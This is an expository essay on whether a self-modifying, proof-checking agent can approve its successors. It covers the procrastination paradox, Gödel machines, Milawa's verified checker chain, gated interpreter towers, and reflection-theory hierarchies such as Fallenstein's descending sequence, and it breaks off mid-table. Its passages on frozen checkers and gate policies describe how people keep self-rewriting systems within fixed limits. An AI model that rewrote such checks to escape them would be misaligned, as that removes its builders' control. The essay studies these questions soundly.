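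Any proposed way around the obstacle must therefore let the agent approve safe rewrites, such as the copy, without letting it approve delay forever. ZFC fails because the agent refuses the copy, and ZFC with its own reflection principle fails because the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares warn that the informal argument for waiting requires only that the agent have enough trust in its next self's reasoning, however the agent works. They cite two earlier papers, one by Yudkowsky and one by Fallenstein, that used versions of this argument against two other proposals, the second of which was based on probabilities.

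A proposal that uses only consistent theories can still fail the test. A consistent theory can prove the sentence "someone will press the button later" even when it is false, because checking any finite number of steps cannot refute it. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the endless delay to a sequence of theories, one for each agent, in which every theory treats the next as sound. According to the discussion under the post, such a system would be unsound, because it would prove that someone eventually presses the button when nobody does.

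One commenter on the post finds the paradox hard to take seriously because no real machine runs forever and so many ways of reasoning break down on infinite problems. The reply is that even in the infinite case, a person sees at once that the only way to get the job done is to press the button now, so the formal reasoning must be missing something that the person has.

The argument for waiting fails if delay reduces the value of pressing. If each step of delay reduces it by a tenth, for example, then EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(next), and the four-line proof shows only that EU(wait) ≥ 0.9, but the target theorem requires 1. A one-in-ten chance at each step that the machine breaks down for good would have the same effect.

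But a theory with its own reflection principle is still inconsistent, and the Checker would still pass a proof that exploited the contradiction. Discounting also changes the goal. A participant in the same discussion asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Discounting misrepresents the goal of anyone who answers no.

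### A fallback that keeps checking proofs

With ZFC, the agent presses the button only because pressing is the fallback. In a Gödel machine, the fallback is to carry on unchanged.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the environment by any ordinary method. The other searches for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that switching to it now has strictly higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The proofs use axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function. The machine carries out a rewrite once it finds such a proof. Until then the search continues, so the value of leaving the program as it is includes the value of any rewrites the search would find later.

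This makes the comparison demanding, as Schmidhuber intends. A rewrite that beats carrying on must also beat waiting for a better one, so the machine will not make a small improvement when a larger one is coming. Schmidhuber calls this result the global optimality theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent. The theorem applies to any rewrite the machine makes but doesn't guarantee that it will make one.

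In the terms of Fallenstein and Soares, a Gödel machine is a proof-checking agent whose fallback is to become another proof-checking agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on. They argue that this makes the target theorem very hard to prove. The reservoir program's fallback was to leave the pumps alone, and T could work out that this was worth 0.50. The value of a machine that goes on checking proofs depends on which proofs it will accept. Suppose the Proposer suggests switching to a fixed pumping schedule worth 0.65, and that the possibilities for the unchanged machine are these (the figures are illustrative):

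| Case | Value of leaving the machine unchanged |
|---|---|
| T is consistent | 0.55 |
| T is inconsistent, and the machine happens to accept a plan to drain the basin | 0.10 |
| T is inconsistent, and the machine happens to accept the best possible policy | 0.80 |

If T is inconsistent, every policy has a valid proof in its favour, and the machine's behaviour depends on which proof the Proposer happens to submit. That could, by luck, be a proof for the best policy. To prove that the schedule beats carrying on, T would have to rule out the last row of the table, which it cannot do in general because it cannot prove its own consistency. Designers who believe that T is consistent can see that the schedule would gain 0.10, but the machine never adopts it.

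The proof for approving a successor needed a lower bound on what a proof-checking agent would achieve. A Gödel machine must also prove in T an upper bound on what its fallback would achieve, because the fallback is a proof-checking agent too.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, which replaces "higher" with "at least as high". This doesn't help with the schedule, because 0.65 is still less than 0.80, but it would help with a rewrite that provably matched the best possible policy, since the unchanged machine couldn't beat that policy even with luck.

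The button example shows how much depends on the choice of fallback. Suppose that waiting is now the fallback, and that the agent may press only with a proof that pressing is strictly better. It must prove EU(wait) < 1, which means that no later self would press. But if the Proposer submitted a valid proof of this, the program would press the button, and ZFC could prove that it does. The next self runs the same program, so ZFC could also prove that it would press, and therefore that EU(wait) = 1. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent never presses. The relaxed target theorem avoids this, because pressing is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. Any penalty for delay also avoids it, and Schmidhuber's utility function does count the time spent searching for proofs.

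The machine can sometimes prove that an action is strictly better than its fallback, so Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that it never can is a little too strong. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, a machine starts with a problem solver that needs a long set-up phase, during which it earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. Schmidhuber points out that there can be a short proof in favour of breaking off the set-up and pressing the lever. The proof does not need T to be consistent, because every moment of set-up loses a reward that no later policy can win back, so even the luckiest unchanged machine does worse. Their objection still applies to more modest improvements, like the pumping schedule, which a lucky unchanged machine could beat.

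### Schmidhuber on Gödelian limits

Schmidhuber notes that, because of Gödel's theorems, the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove to be improvements, even with unlimited computing power. He mentions axioms that are too weak, and "pathological" environments and utility functions in which the machine can never prove a target theorem. He thinks these limits should not worry us, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either".

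This reply is fair for improvements that nobody can justify. It doesn't answer the objection about the fallback, because people can justify the pumping schedule. They need only assume that T is consistent, as Schmidhuber does in the global optimality theorem. The machine cannot use this assumption unless T proves it. There is also nothing pathological about the reservoir.

Adding "T is consistent" as an axiom only moves the problem to the enlarged theory, in which the unchanged machine would then check its proofs. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) lets the machine change its own axioms if the change is provably useful under the old ones. Its example is adding theorems that already follow from the original axioms, which can shorten proofs but does not make any new sentence provable.

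Schmidhuber has a separate answer to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive. A proof of the target theorem shows that a rewrite is good with all later rewrites taken into account, so a single proof deals with every level. He is right about what the theorem has to cover, but this requirement also makes the theorem harder to prove, because the natural way to cover all later rewrites is with the reflection principle.

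A more promising case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove such a change worthwhile without calculating the utility of either machine. If the faster machine did everything the slower one would do, only sooner, the two could be compared in T without proving that their proofs lead to true conclusions. But Schmidhuber notes that the same search method can produce different proofs when started at different times, because it may read inputs that change. The faster machine might therefore accept different rewrites. If T is inconsistent, the slower machine could be the one that happens to find the best policy, and T cannot rule this out.

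Schmidhuber's group knew of the problem by 2013, when Bas Steunebrink, a member working on a Gödel machine, listed the implications of Löb's theorem among the remaining "possible theoretical hurdles" in an interview with MIRI (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed systems that people would teach and test as the systems grew, and described "proof-theoretical issues" as a distraction. They doubted proof-based safety because a machine might perfect itself according to a utility function that was flawed from the start, a concern unrelated to Löb's theorem.

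## Keeping the checker fixed, or admitting only checkers that prove nothing new

A Gödel machine's target theorem has to cover every rewrite that might follow the one it approves. Builders can require less to be proved at each replacement if they also limit what a replacement may change. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that may replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file.

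### A frozen checker

The simplest rule considered has two conditions. First, the update must come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, meaning that it will not overwrite the file while it is the running version. Second, its replacement mechanism, which includes the Checker, must either match the old one symbol for symbol or be missing, in which case the update can never be replaced.

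Suppose version 5 is running and the Proposer submits version 6. The proof concerns only what version 6's own code does to the disk, so it is ordinary program verification and doesn't need to refer to provability. Version 6 may later install a version 7, but only through the same mechanism, which requires the same kind of proof about version 7.

The designers can then argue by induction. They verify the initial version themselves. Any new version that a running version installs has a valid proof in T that it is safe until the next replacement. If T is sound, the new version is safe until then, so no version ever overwrites the file. This argument relies on the correctness of the Checker's code and on the reflection principle for T. Since the mechanism never changes, the designers need to establish both only once, as Fallenstein and Kumar point out. They can do it in a theory stronger than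 T, or they can just believe that T is sound. The operating system itself never needs the reflection principle.

Leaving the Checker unchanged would not be enough. The reservoir program's identical copy also had an unchanged Checker, but the parent could not approve it because the theorem the parent had to prove covered everything the copy would ever do. The operating system avoids this problem because each proof covers only the time until the next replacement, and the designers' induction covers all later versions. This works for a rule like "never overwrite the file", which holds overall if it holds while each version runs. It would also work for "never drain the basin" if the builders put the valves behind the frozen Checker and let updates rewrite everything else. But it would not let the parent prove that an update is worth at least 0.508, since that depends on what later versions do.

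Nobody can ever improve the Checker through this mechanism. The text comparison rejects any replacement that is faster, accepts shorter proofs, or has a bug repaired. This is a serious restriction, because proofs that spell out every step can be enormous.

### Comparing what two checkers can prove

Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Jared Davis built it for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. It accepts a new checker only with a proof that everything the new one accepts was already provable under the original rules. Such a checker is conservative. If T is the original theory and T′ the new one, the condition is

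□′φ → □φ, for every sentence φ.

The reservoir parent needed the reflection principle □′φ → φ, which differs only in lacking the box on the right. With the box, T has to prove only that the existence of one proof implies the existence of another, not that it implies a fact about water. T can prove this by describing a method for converting proofs in T′ into proofs in T and showing that the method always works, without assuming that either kind of proof leads to the truth.

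For an identical copy, T′ is T and the condition becomes □φ → □φ. This is a tautology, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle to proving it.

Milawa's original checker, for example, has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". It lets a proof introduce "not-A or A" at any point, and it has a rule called cut, which takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and yields "B or C". If C is A, cut gives "B or A". A new checker that allows the swap in a single step proves nothing new, because anyone could expand each swap into these two steps. To extend this to whole proofs, one starts from the premises and shows that each line has an old-style proof if the earlier lines do.

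Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the formal version of the condition the fidelity claim. It states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there exists a fully detailed proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept. The user must prove this claim to the current checker before a command called "switch" installs the new one. Each claim refers to the original checker, no matter how many switches have come before. As Moore explains in *Milawa*, nobody has to produce the detailed proofs, because it is enough to have shown that they exist.

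The claim doesn't require a new checker to accept any proofs. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would satisfy it, and that installing such a checker would be safe but useless. A reservoir successor with this checker would take its fallback action forever.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa starts with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, of which the first 800 define the original checker, called Level 1. Level 1 accepts only proofs written in the most primitive steps of the logic. The prover that people want to use has tactics that split a problem into cases or use thousands of stored rules to simplify a formula, and proving those tactics faithful in primitive steps was impractical. Davis therefore used a series of intermediate checkers, each accepting shorter proofs than the last.

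Level 2 adds 26 derived rules, including the swap and another that replaces eight primitive steps with one. These additions are modest, but the Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. About four-fifths of the definitions and theorems are general groundwork not specific to Level 2.

Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by having Milawa construct the same moderately difficult proof at each level. The proof establishes that Milawa's routine for evaluating expressions is faithful to its logic. Proof size is in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

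| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 8 h 44 min |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling clauses | 1,117 | 47 min |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 min |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 7 min |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 3 min |

At Level 1 the attempt failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11 the proof became about 300 times smaller, although the reduction at each step depends heavily on the proof. The full series of proofs, from Level 1 to the installation of Level 11, contains 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 GB.

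It is debatable how much of this saving depends on replacing the checker. John Harrison's 1995 survey, *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, argued that nobody had adequately shown that fully expanded proofs were unworkable or that shortcuts of this kind were useful in practice. The failed attempt at Level 1 is some evidence against him. But Davis and Myreen acknowledge that the kind of prover Harrison defended can discard each step after checking it, while Milawa has to store the whole proof. They also acknowledge that the logics of those provers probably allow much shorter proofs. Milawa is the closer match for an agent that checks complete proofs from an untrusted Proposer.

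### What the designers must still believe

The idea is much older than Milawa. In *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers*, Davis and Schwartz (1977) designed on paper a proof checker that could take on new rules of inference. They wanted it to stay in use for a long time, and a single plausible but unsound rule could ruin its library of verified theorems. So they required each new rule to come with a proof of a "justifying sentence", which states that whenever the rule derives a conclusion from premises that are all theorems, the conclusion is also a theorem. One of their examples is a rule that accepts certain algebraic identities in one step after a routine calculation.

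Davis and Schwartz defined the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that gets the system to accept it, or infinity if there is none. New rules can never reduce an infinite difficulty to a finite one. They conjectured that new rules would greatly reduce the difficulty of many other sentences, but could not prove this in general. Milawa's table is good evidence for the conjecture.

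Davis and Schwartz also proved that rules added in this way never make anything newly provable. Suppose T has proved the justifying sentence for a new rule, and someone uses the rule to derive φ from theorems. T then proves □φ, the statement that φ has a proof. To conclude that φ really has a proof, Davis and Schwartz assume what they call weak ω-consistency, which says that if T proves there is a number with some property that a computer can check, then there is such a number. T cannot carry out this step itself if it is consistent, because a proof of its own weak ω-consistency would also give a proof of its own consistency.

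Consistency alone would not be enough. Adding "PA proves a contradiction" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. Because this theory contains PA's axioms, it proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in it. So it proves □′φ → □φ for any T′. An agent that used this theory would certify as conservative a checker that accepts every proposal, including the one to drain the basin.

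Kookamara, the site that hosts Milawa's documentation, describes the series of checkers as a chain of trust in which people trust checker A, A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on. Trusting A has to include trusting what it proves about the existence of proofs. In his dissertation, Jared Davis relied on people reading the Level 1 program and convincing themselves that it was correct. ACL2's *Milawa* page says that, at some level, the dissertation simply assumes the kernel is correct.

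Davis and Myreen replaced this assumption with a proof. They used HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to prove Milawa's logic sound. Soundness means that everything the logic proves is true, so when Milawa has proved a fidelity claim, the detailed proofs it refers to exist. They also proved that the kernel's source code follows the logic and that the machine runs the code correctly. For the last part they built Jitawa, a Lisp system with 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86 processors. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas as theorems. This holds for every input, including any sequence of switches.

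A system that always stopped with an error would satisfy this theorem too. To rule that out, Davis and Myreen ran the whole series of proofs on Jitawa. The run took five days and produced no error. The two systems took about four person-years of programming and proof.

The work uncovered two minor bugs in a kernel that its author had deliberately kept simple and that many careful people had read. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists as axioms. Davis and Myreen could not see how to derive a falsehood from either, but a checker that could not be changed would have kept both bugs permanently.

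They also list what a sceptic could still doubt: HOL4 and the software beneath it, their model of the processor, the operating system, and whether their definitions mean what they intended. A small unverified C program starts the verified code and handles its input and output.

### Agreement without truth

A reservoir parent could have all of Milawa's proofs and still turn its successor down. Suppose the successor has a conservative checker. In what the parent can prove from the successor's source code, conservativity lets it replace provability in T′ with provability in T:

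for every o′, either □φ(o′, successor(o′)) or successor(o′) = fallback′(o′).

So the parent has proved that it would have agreed with every departure from the fallback if given the right proof. To derive the guarantee it needs from this, it would have to use the reflection principle for T again.

Milawa avoids this obstacle because it has a different rule for acting. The kernel does not require a proof that the new checker's theorems are true. It installs the checker once it has a proof of agreement, and it is left to people outside the system to believe that the original theory is sound. A reservoir program could have a similar rule. Its Checker would still require the usual proof that the new fallback is good enough, and otherwise only a proof that T could justify each of the successor's departures. Designers who believe T is sound should be happy with this rule, since it lets the parent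 approve a copy of itself. Nik Weaver's broader rules for when a machine may act develop the same idea.

But even with the new rule, the agent can never move to a stronger theory. Let T′ be T plus the axiom ¬□⊥, the formal statement that T is consistent. T′ proves this axiom, but by Gödel's second theorem T does not if it is consistent, so T′ is not conservative over T. Anyone who believes T is sound has to believe T′ is sound too, but a conservativity rule excludes T′.

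Davis and Schwartz thought mathematicians would lose little under this restriction. They knew that stronger axioms settle more sentences of arithmetic and can make proofs of some others far shorter, but the examples seemed artificial, and ordinary set theory already covered almost everything mathematicians might want to prove. For an agent that has to approve other proof checkers, however, those examples are the ones that matter. If T refutes the target theorem for draining the basin, then T′ can prove that no Checker using T will ever let the basin drain, which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

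Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that a system like Milawa could require a proof that the new checker is sound, instead of a proof that it is conservative. Everything the new checker accepted would then be true, and not only provable in the old checker. They leave comparing the two tests to future work.

Requiring T to prove soundness outright is stricter than requiring conservativity. Suppose T ⊢ □′φ → φ for every φ, and T′ proves a particular φ. T can verify that proof by calculation, so T ⊢ □′φ, and therefore T ⊢ φ. Every checker that passes the soundness test is therefore conservative. The converse fails for an identical copy of T, which is trivially conservative but cannot pass the soundness test unless T is inconsistent.

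The soundness test can admit more checkers if the proof may use an assumption that goes beyond T. Fallenstein and Kumar work in HOL, which can prove that its own theorems are true in every model of a certain kind. To conclude that the theorems are true, they also have to assume that such a model exists, which HOL cannot prove if it is consistent. With that assumption, a system could accept a checker for HOL itself, or for HOL plus an axiom stating that HOL is consistent. The builders would then have to believe the assumption as well as the original axioms.

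### Gates above gates

Milawa accepts a new checker at one point, under a rule that never changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which such rules can change too. It is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, an interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on. A program can alter the interpreter running it. Earlier towers allowed any alteration, which made it very hard to reason about what a program would do.

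Amin puts a gate between each level and the next. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but the proposal must include the evidence that the gate's policy requires. The policy for the gate between levels 0 and 1 is stored at level 1, where a program can change it only by passing the gate between levels 1 and 2.

The worked example changes what happens when a program uses a number as a function. In ordinary Lisp the expression (2 3 4) is an error, because 2 is not a function. The altered interpreter multiplies the numbers and returns 24. The proposal includes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. "Conservative" here means that existing behaviour stays the same, so (+ 1 2) still returns 3, but the interpreter may give answers where it previously gave none. Milawa's condition is stricter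 in this respect, since a new checker may not prove anything new. The gate rejects another proposal, which would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then return 6, so no proof of conservativity exists.

This arrangement raises the question of why the top gate should be trusted. A policy is only as reliable as the gate that controls changes to it. *lean emerald*, a repository with code for the tower, includes a test in which the multiplication rule passes a gate whose policy is to accept everything. If a program could install that policy at the lowest gate, the doubling rule would pass as well. The gate above has to prevent this, but its own policy can be changed through the gate above that.

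The older system that inspired the design has no top level. In *lean-grey*, a formalisation of that system, namin describes its tower as infinite, with levels created only when a program needs them. But adding levels does not answer the question, because each new gate needs its own good policy. Every level can rely on the next without anything ever supplying the guarantee, just as the agent kept leaving the button to its next self.

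In practice the guarantee comes from outside the tower. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, stays trusted throughout, and no gate gives access to it. A related version in *lean-green* (namin) also takes its policies from a table of verified ones, so a gate cannot adopt an arbitrary, newly written policy. The levels inside the tower can change a great deal, but they all depend on a frozen checker, and anyone who relies on its verdicts must believe that Lean's logic is sound. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

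## Hierarchies of theories: finite chains, and an endless chain for safety goals

A conservativity rule lets an agent approve a copy of itself by weakening what the Checker requires. Another approach still requires a proof of the target theorem but changes the successor's theory. Because the parent cannot prove the reflection principle for its own theory, the builders supply a series of different theories.

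### Seven rewrites

The simplest series, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, starts from set theory and adds one reflection principle at a time:

- T(0) is ZFC.
- T(n+1) is T(n) plus the axioms "for every number k, □ₙφ(k) → φ(k)", one for each formula φ. Here □ₙφ means that there is a proof of φ in T(n).

Suppose the reservoir program checks proofs in T(7), and the Proposer suggests moving to the more reliable computer with a Checker that uses T(6). The step that failed before is now an axiom of T(7). The rest of the approval proof succeeds, and the parent installs the successor.

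That successor can approve one that uses T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites, the running agent uses T(0). It can still open valves, because that takes only an ordinary proof, but it cannot use the same argument to approve another agent that uses ZFC. It could approve a successor that uses a much weaker theory, such as PA, but the chain would still be finite.

Leaving the program unchanged counts as a rewrite, so it uses up a level just as an upgrade does. If the machine makes one decision per second, and each decision has to leave a proof-checking agent in charge, it reaches T(0) after seven seconds even if nobody improves it.

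The builders also need a reason to believe the higher theories. Fallenstein and Soares note that every T(n) is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Set theorists commonly make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

### Infinite levels, finite chains

Seven is an arbitrary choice, and the builders could start at T(1,000,000) or even above all the finite levels. Ordinals are numbers that continue the count past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω·2. Alan Turing extended theories along the ordinals by adding consistency statements, and Solomon Feferman later did the same with reflection principles. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes how each next level in these progressions adds a principle about the level below, while a level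 like ω, which has no level immediately below it, combines everything from the lower levels.

T(ω) contains the axioms of every T(n). For each n, it proves the reflection principle for T(n), since that is an axiom of T(n+1). An agent that uses T(ω) can therefore approve a successor at level 5 or at level 10^100, but not one whose finite level will be decided later. That would require reflection for all the finite levels at once. Any proof in T(ω) uses only finitely many axioms and so is already a proof in some T(n), which means that reflection for all the finite levels at once would amount to reflection for T(ω). Löb's theorem rules this out if T(ω) is consistent.

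Once the agent has chosen a finite level n, at most n further rewrites are left. An agent at level ω+1 can hand over to an agent at level ω, which can choose n after it has seen more of the world. An agent at ω·2 can postpone the choice many times. But every chain still ends, because any nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and the levels in an endless descent would not have one.

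Infinite levels also bring a new difficulty. Adding a reflection principle for T(ω) requires a program or formula that describes the axioms of T(ω), and different descriptions of the same axioms can give different results. Turing proved that, for any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", there is some description of the levels up to ω+1 under which the theory at the top, built on PA, proves the statement. His method hides the statement's truth in an odd description of the starting axioms, and the consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof. Turing remarked that one could "prove" Fermat's last theorem this way, if it was true, and that his result was therefore "of no value". Builders who accept an infinite level also accept a particular description of it, along with any claim hidden inside.

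### What a step down costs

A successor installed at a lower level can prove less mathematics than its parent. A well-known example starts from PA instead of ZFC.

To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and carry on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches 0, after a number of steps with about 121 million digits.

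Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. Yet for each particular starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0. In the worst case, the proof is the whole calculation. There are also proofs that follow a general pattern, and PA can prove that the pattern works for every starting number. So PA proves "for every m, there is a proof in PA that the sequence from m reaches 0".

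The reflection principle supplies the missing step from "there is a proof" to "it is so." Let T(0) be PA and let T(1) be PA plus its reflection principle. T(1) proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, which T(0) does not prove. Suppose a program computes the Goodstein sequence for whatever number an operator types and then reopens a valve. An agent that uses T(1) can prove that the valve will always reopen. Its successor, using T(0), can prove this for any particular number, such as 4 or 4,000, but not for all numbers at once.

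If the chain starts from ZFC, the Goodstein example no longer applies, because ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem. But every step still loses at least one theorem, since T(n+1) proves that T(n) is consistent and T(n) does not.

### Is a very long chain good enough?

A finite but extremely long chain might be all anyone needs, according to one reviewer in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned before deciding on a grant to MIRI. To the reviewer, the obstacle seemed to have easier ways out than those MIRI usually pursued, since agents could produce new agents "up to any finite depth" by repeatedly adding reflection axioms. The reviewer recognised that MIRI knew of this option and found it unsatisfying, and thought MIRI's dissatisfaction reasonable.

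A rough calculation supports the objection. A machine that rewrote itself once a second for ten billion years would use about 3 × 10^17 levels. Its builders could start it at T(10^18), a level whose label is only 19 digits long. Each approval would need one reflection principle, which is already among the parent's axioms. The same inaccessible cardinal that covers T(7) also covers T(10^18).

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted that finite approaches help "in a sense". But MIRI's researchers wanted to know why the best available models of abstract reasoning break down when applied to themselves. They were not planning to run such agents, and they were not simply "unwilling to pick a big number". On this view, a large number could get an agent to approve its copy without explaining why the agent would otherwise refuse.

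Someone who had to build a proof-checking agent could reasonably take the reviewer's advice. But oddly, an agent at level 10^18 still cannot approve an exact copy of itself, although its builders can see that the copy is as reliable as the original. It can approve only an agent that can prove a little less.

### Weaker and weaker

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* tells a parable in which a mathematician proves a theorem by citing the fact that her advisor proved it. The advisor's proof cites her own advisor, and so on without end, so infinitely many people have "proved" a theorem for which nobody has an actual argument. The post explains that this cannot happen in a sound proof system. PA can accept a theorem based on someone else's proof only if that person used a weaker system, so each advisor would need a weaker system than the student's, and the chain would have to end after finitely many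 steps.

This is true of the chains above, which builders construct from the bottom up, but not of every series of ever weaker theories. Positive whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but positive fractions can, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A series of theories can also get weaker forever, although finding one whose theories are consistent takes some care.

The obvious attempt is a series S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, in which S(n) is PA plus the axiom "S(n+1) is consistent". No theory in the series refers to its own consistency, but all of them are inconsistent. To see why, let A be the sentence "every S(n) is inconsistent".

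1. Suppose PA proves A. Every S(n) includes PA, so every S(n) proves that S(n+1) is inconsistent.
2. S(n) also has the axiom that S(n+1) is consistent. So S(n) contradicts itself, and this holds for every n, which is what A states.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. PA proves only truths, so every S(n) is inconsistent.

The argument works only if PA proves, for all n at once, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay established that PA cannot prove this about any computable series of consistent theories extending PA, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) record in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. But they also showed that, if PA does not have to prove it, there can be an endless series in which every theory proves the next one consistent and everything the theories prove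 is true.

### Fallenstein's sequence

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a series of this kind at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, while looking for theories that agents could use. The workshop note by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, changes the failed definition by adding a condition:

S(n) is PA plus the axiom "if n is not the code of a proof of ⊥ in ZFC, then S(n+1) is consistent".

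The condition concerns only numbers, and PA can check it for any particular n by calculation. For example, PA can check whether 5 codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, neither 5 nor any other number does, so S(5) proves that S(6) is consistent, and likewise at every other step. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. The argument that ruled out the simpler series therefore no longer works.

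The definition looks circular because S(0) depends on S(1), which depends on S(2), and no theory comes last. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon presents a result by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one series of theories fits each definition of this type. The diagonal lemma supplies a single formula for "x is an axiom of S(n)" that can refer to its own code.

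The word "descending" in Fallenstein's title refers to the order of trust and strength, while the index goes up. In the finite chain, an agent using T(7) installs one that uses T(6). Here, an agent using S(0) installs one that uses S(1), which installs one that uses S(2). The successor's program can be identical to the parent's except that its counter is one higher, and the counter can keep increasing without limit.

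To see that the theories are consistent, it helps to imagine that ZFC is not. Suppose the number 3 coded a contradiction in ZFC, and no smaller number did. The condition in S(3) would then be false, its extra axiom would add nothing, and S(3) would prove the same theorems as PA. S(2) would amount to PA plus "PA is consistent", S(1) would add a further consistency statement, and S(0) one more. This would be an ordinary finite chain, and ZFC proves every theory in it consistent. Fallenstein's proof turns this into an argument about the real case:

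1. ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S(0) is consistent", by the reasoning just given with an unknown number in place of 3.
2. Turned round, ZFC proves "if S(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. Suppose S(0) really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction by calculation, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, S(0) is consistent.
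5. If S(n) is consistent, then so is S(n+1). Otherwise S(n) could verify the contradiction in S(n+1) by calculation, although it also proves that S(n+1) is consistent.

It follows that every theory in the series is consistent. Each is also sound, because the only axiom that S(n) adds to PA states that S(n+1) is consistent under a certain condition, and S(n+1) is in fact consistent.

The designers therefore need to believe only that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein points out that they can assume even less if the condition refers to proofs in S(0) instead of ZFC. They then need to believe only the theories obtained from PA by adding one consistency statement after another.

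No theory in the series proves its own consistency, so the series does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. S(n) proves everything that S(n+1) proves, and also that S(n+1) is consistent, so each theory is strictly weaker than the one before. But Fallenstein shows that the decline is slight. Logicians measure the strength of theories by assigning them ordinals, and since ordinals cannot descend forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the series has the ordinal of PA. None of them proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, so the agents lack that theorem from the start.

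An agent moves from S(0) to S(1) because, while using S(0), it can approve a successor that uses S(1) but not one that uses S(0). S(0) already proves everything that the later theories prove, but objecting to the move on that ground would also count against using S(0) in the first place, because S(0) plus "S(0) is consistent" is stronger still.

A fair criticism is that the construction is artificial. Łełyk and Walsh observe that endless series generally depend on self-reference or other special tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from theories that mathematicians would use for their own sake. Their results also hold for starting theories stronger than PA, if they are sufficiently sound.

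### Which of the successor's theorems the parent can rely on

The approval proof needs the successor's target theorems to be true, not just the successor to be consistent. S(n) can prove this for safety goals, which require something to hold at every time and allow a computation to check any given time. Let φ be "at every time t, the basin has not been drained".

1. S(n) proves that S(n+1) is consistent.
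2. Suppose S(n+1) proves φ, but φ is false. Then the basin has been drained by some particular time. A calculation for that time refutes φ, and S(n+1) can carry it out because it includes PA.
3. S(n+1) would then prove both φ and its negation, which contradicts line 1.

S(n) proves "if S(n+1) proves φ, then φ" when φ is a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein's example of a goal of this form is "do not destroy the world", assuming that the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time.

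The argument does not work for claims that no finite check can refute, such as "someone presses the button at some time". For these claims, the consistency of S(n+1) does not protect the parent.

One might hope for an endless series in which each theory proves the full reflection principle for the next, covering every kind of goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had built one in their 2013 draft. Its theories are consistent, but as Fallenstein notes, they are unsound. This was not an accident of their construction. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, worked out how far an endless computable series can go:

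| Claims on which each theory proves the next one reliable | Example | Can the first theory be reliable on such claims too? |
|---|---|---|
| Π1: for every x, a checkable fact | The basin is never drained | Yes |
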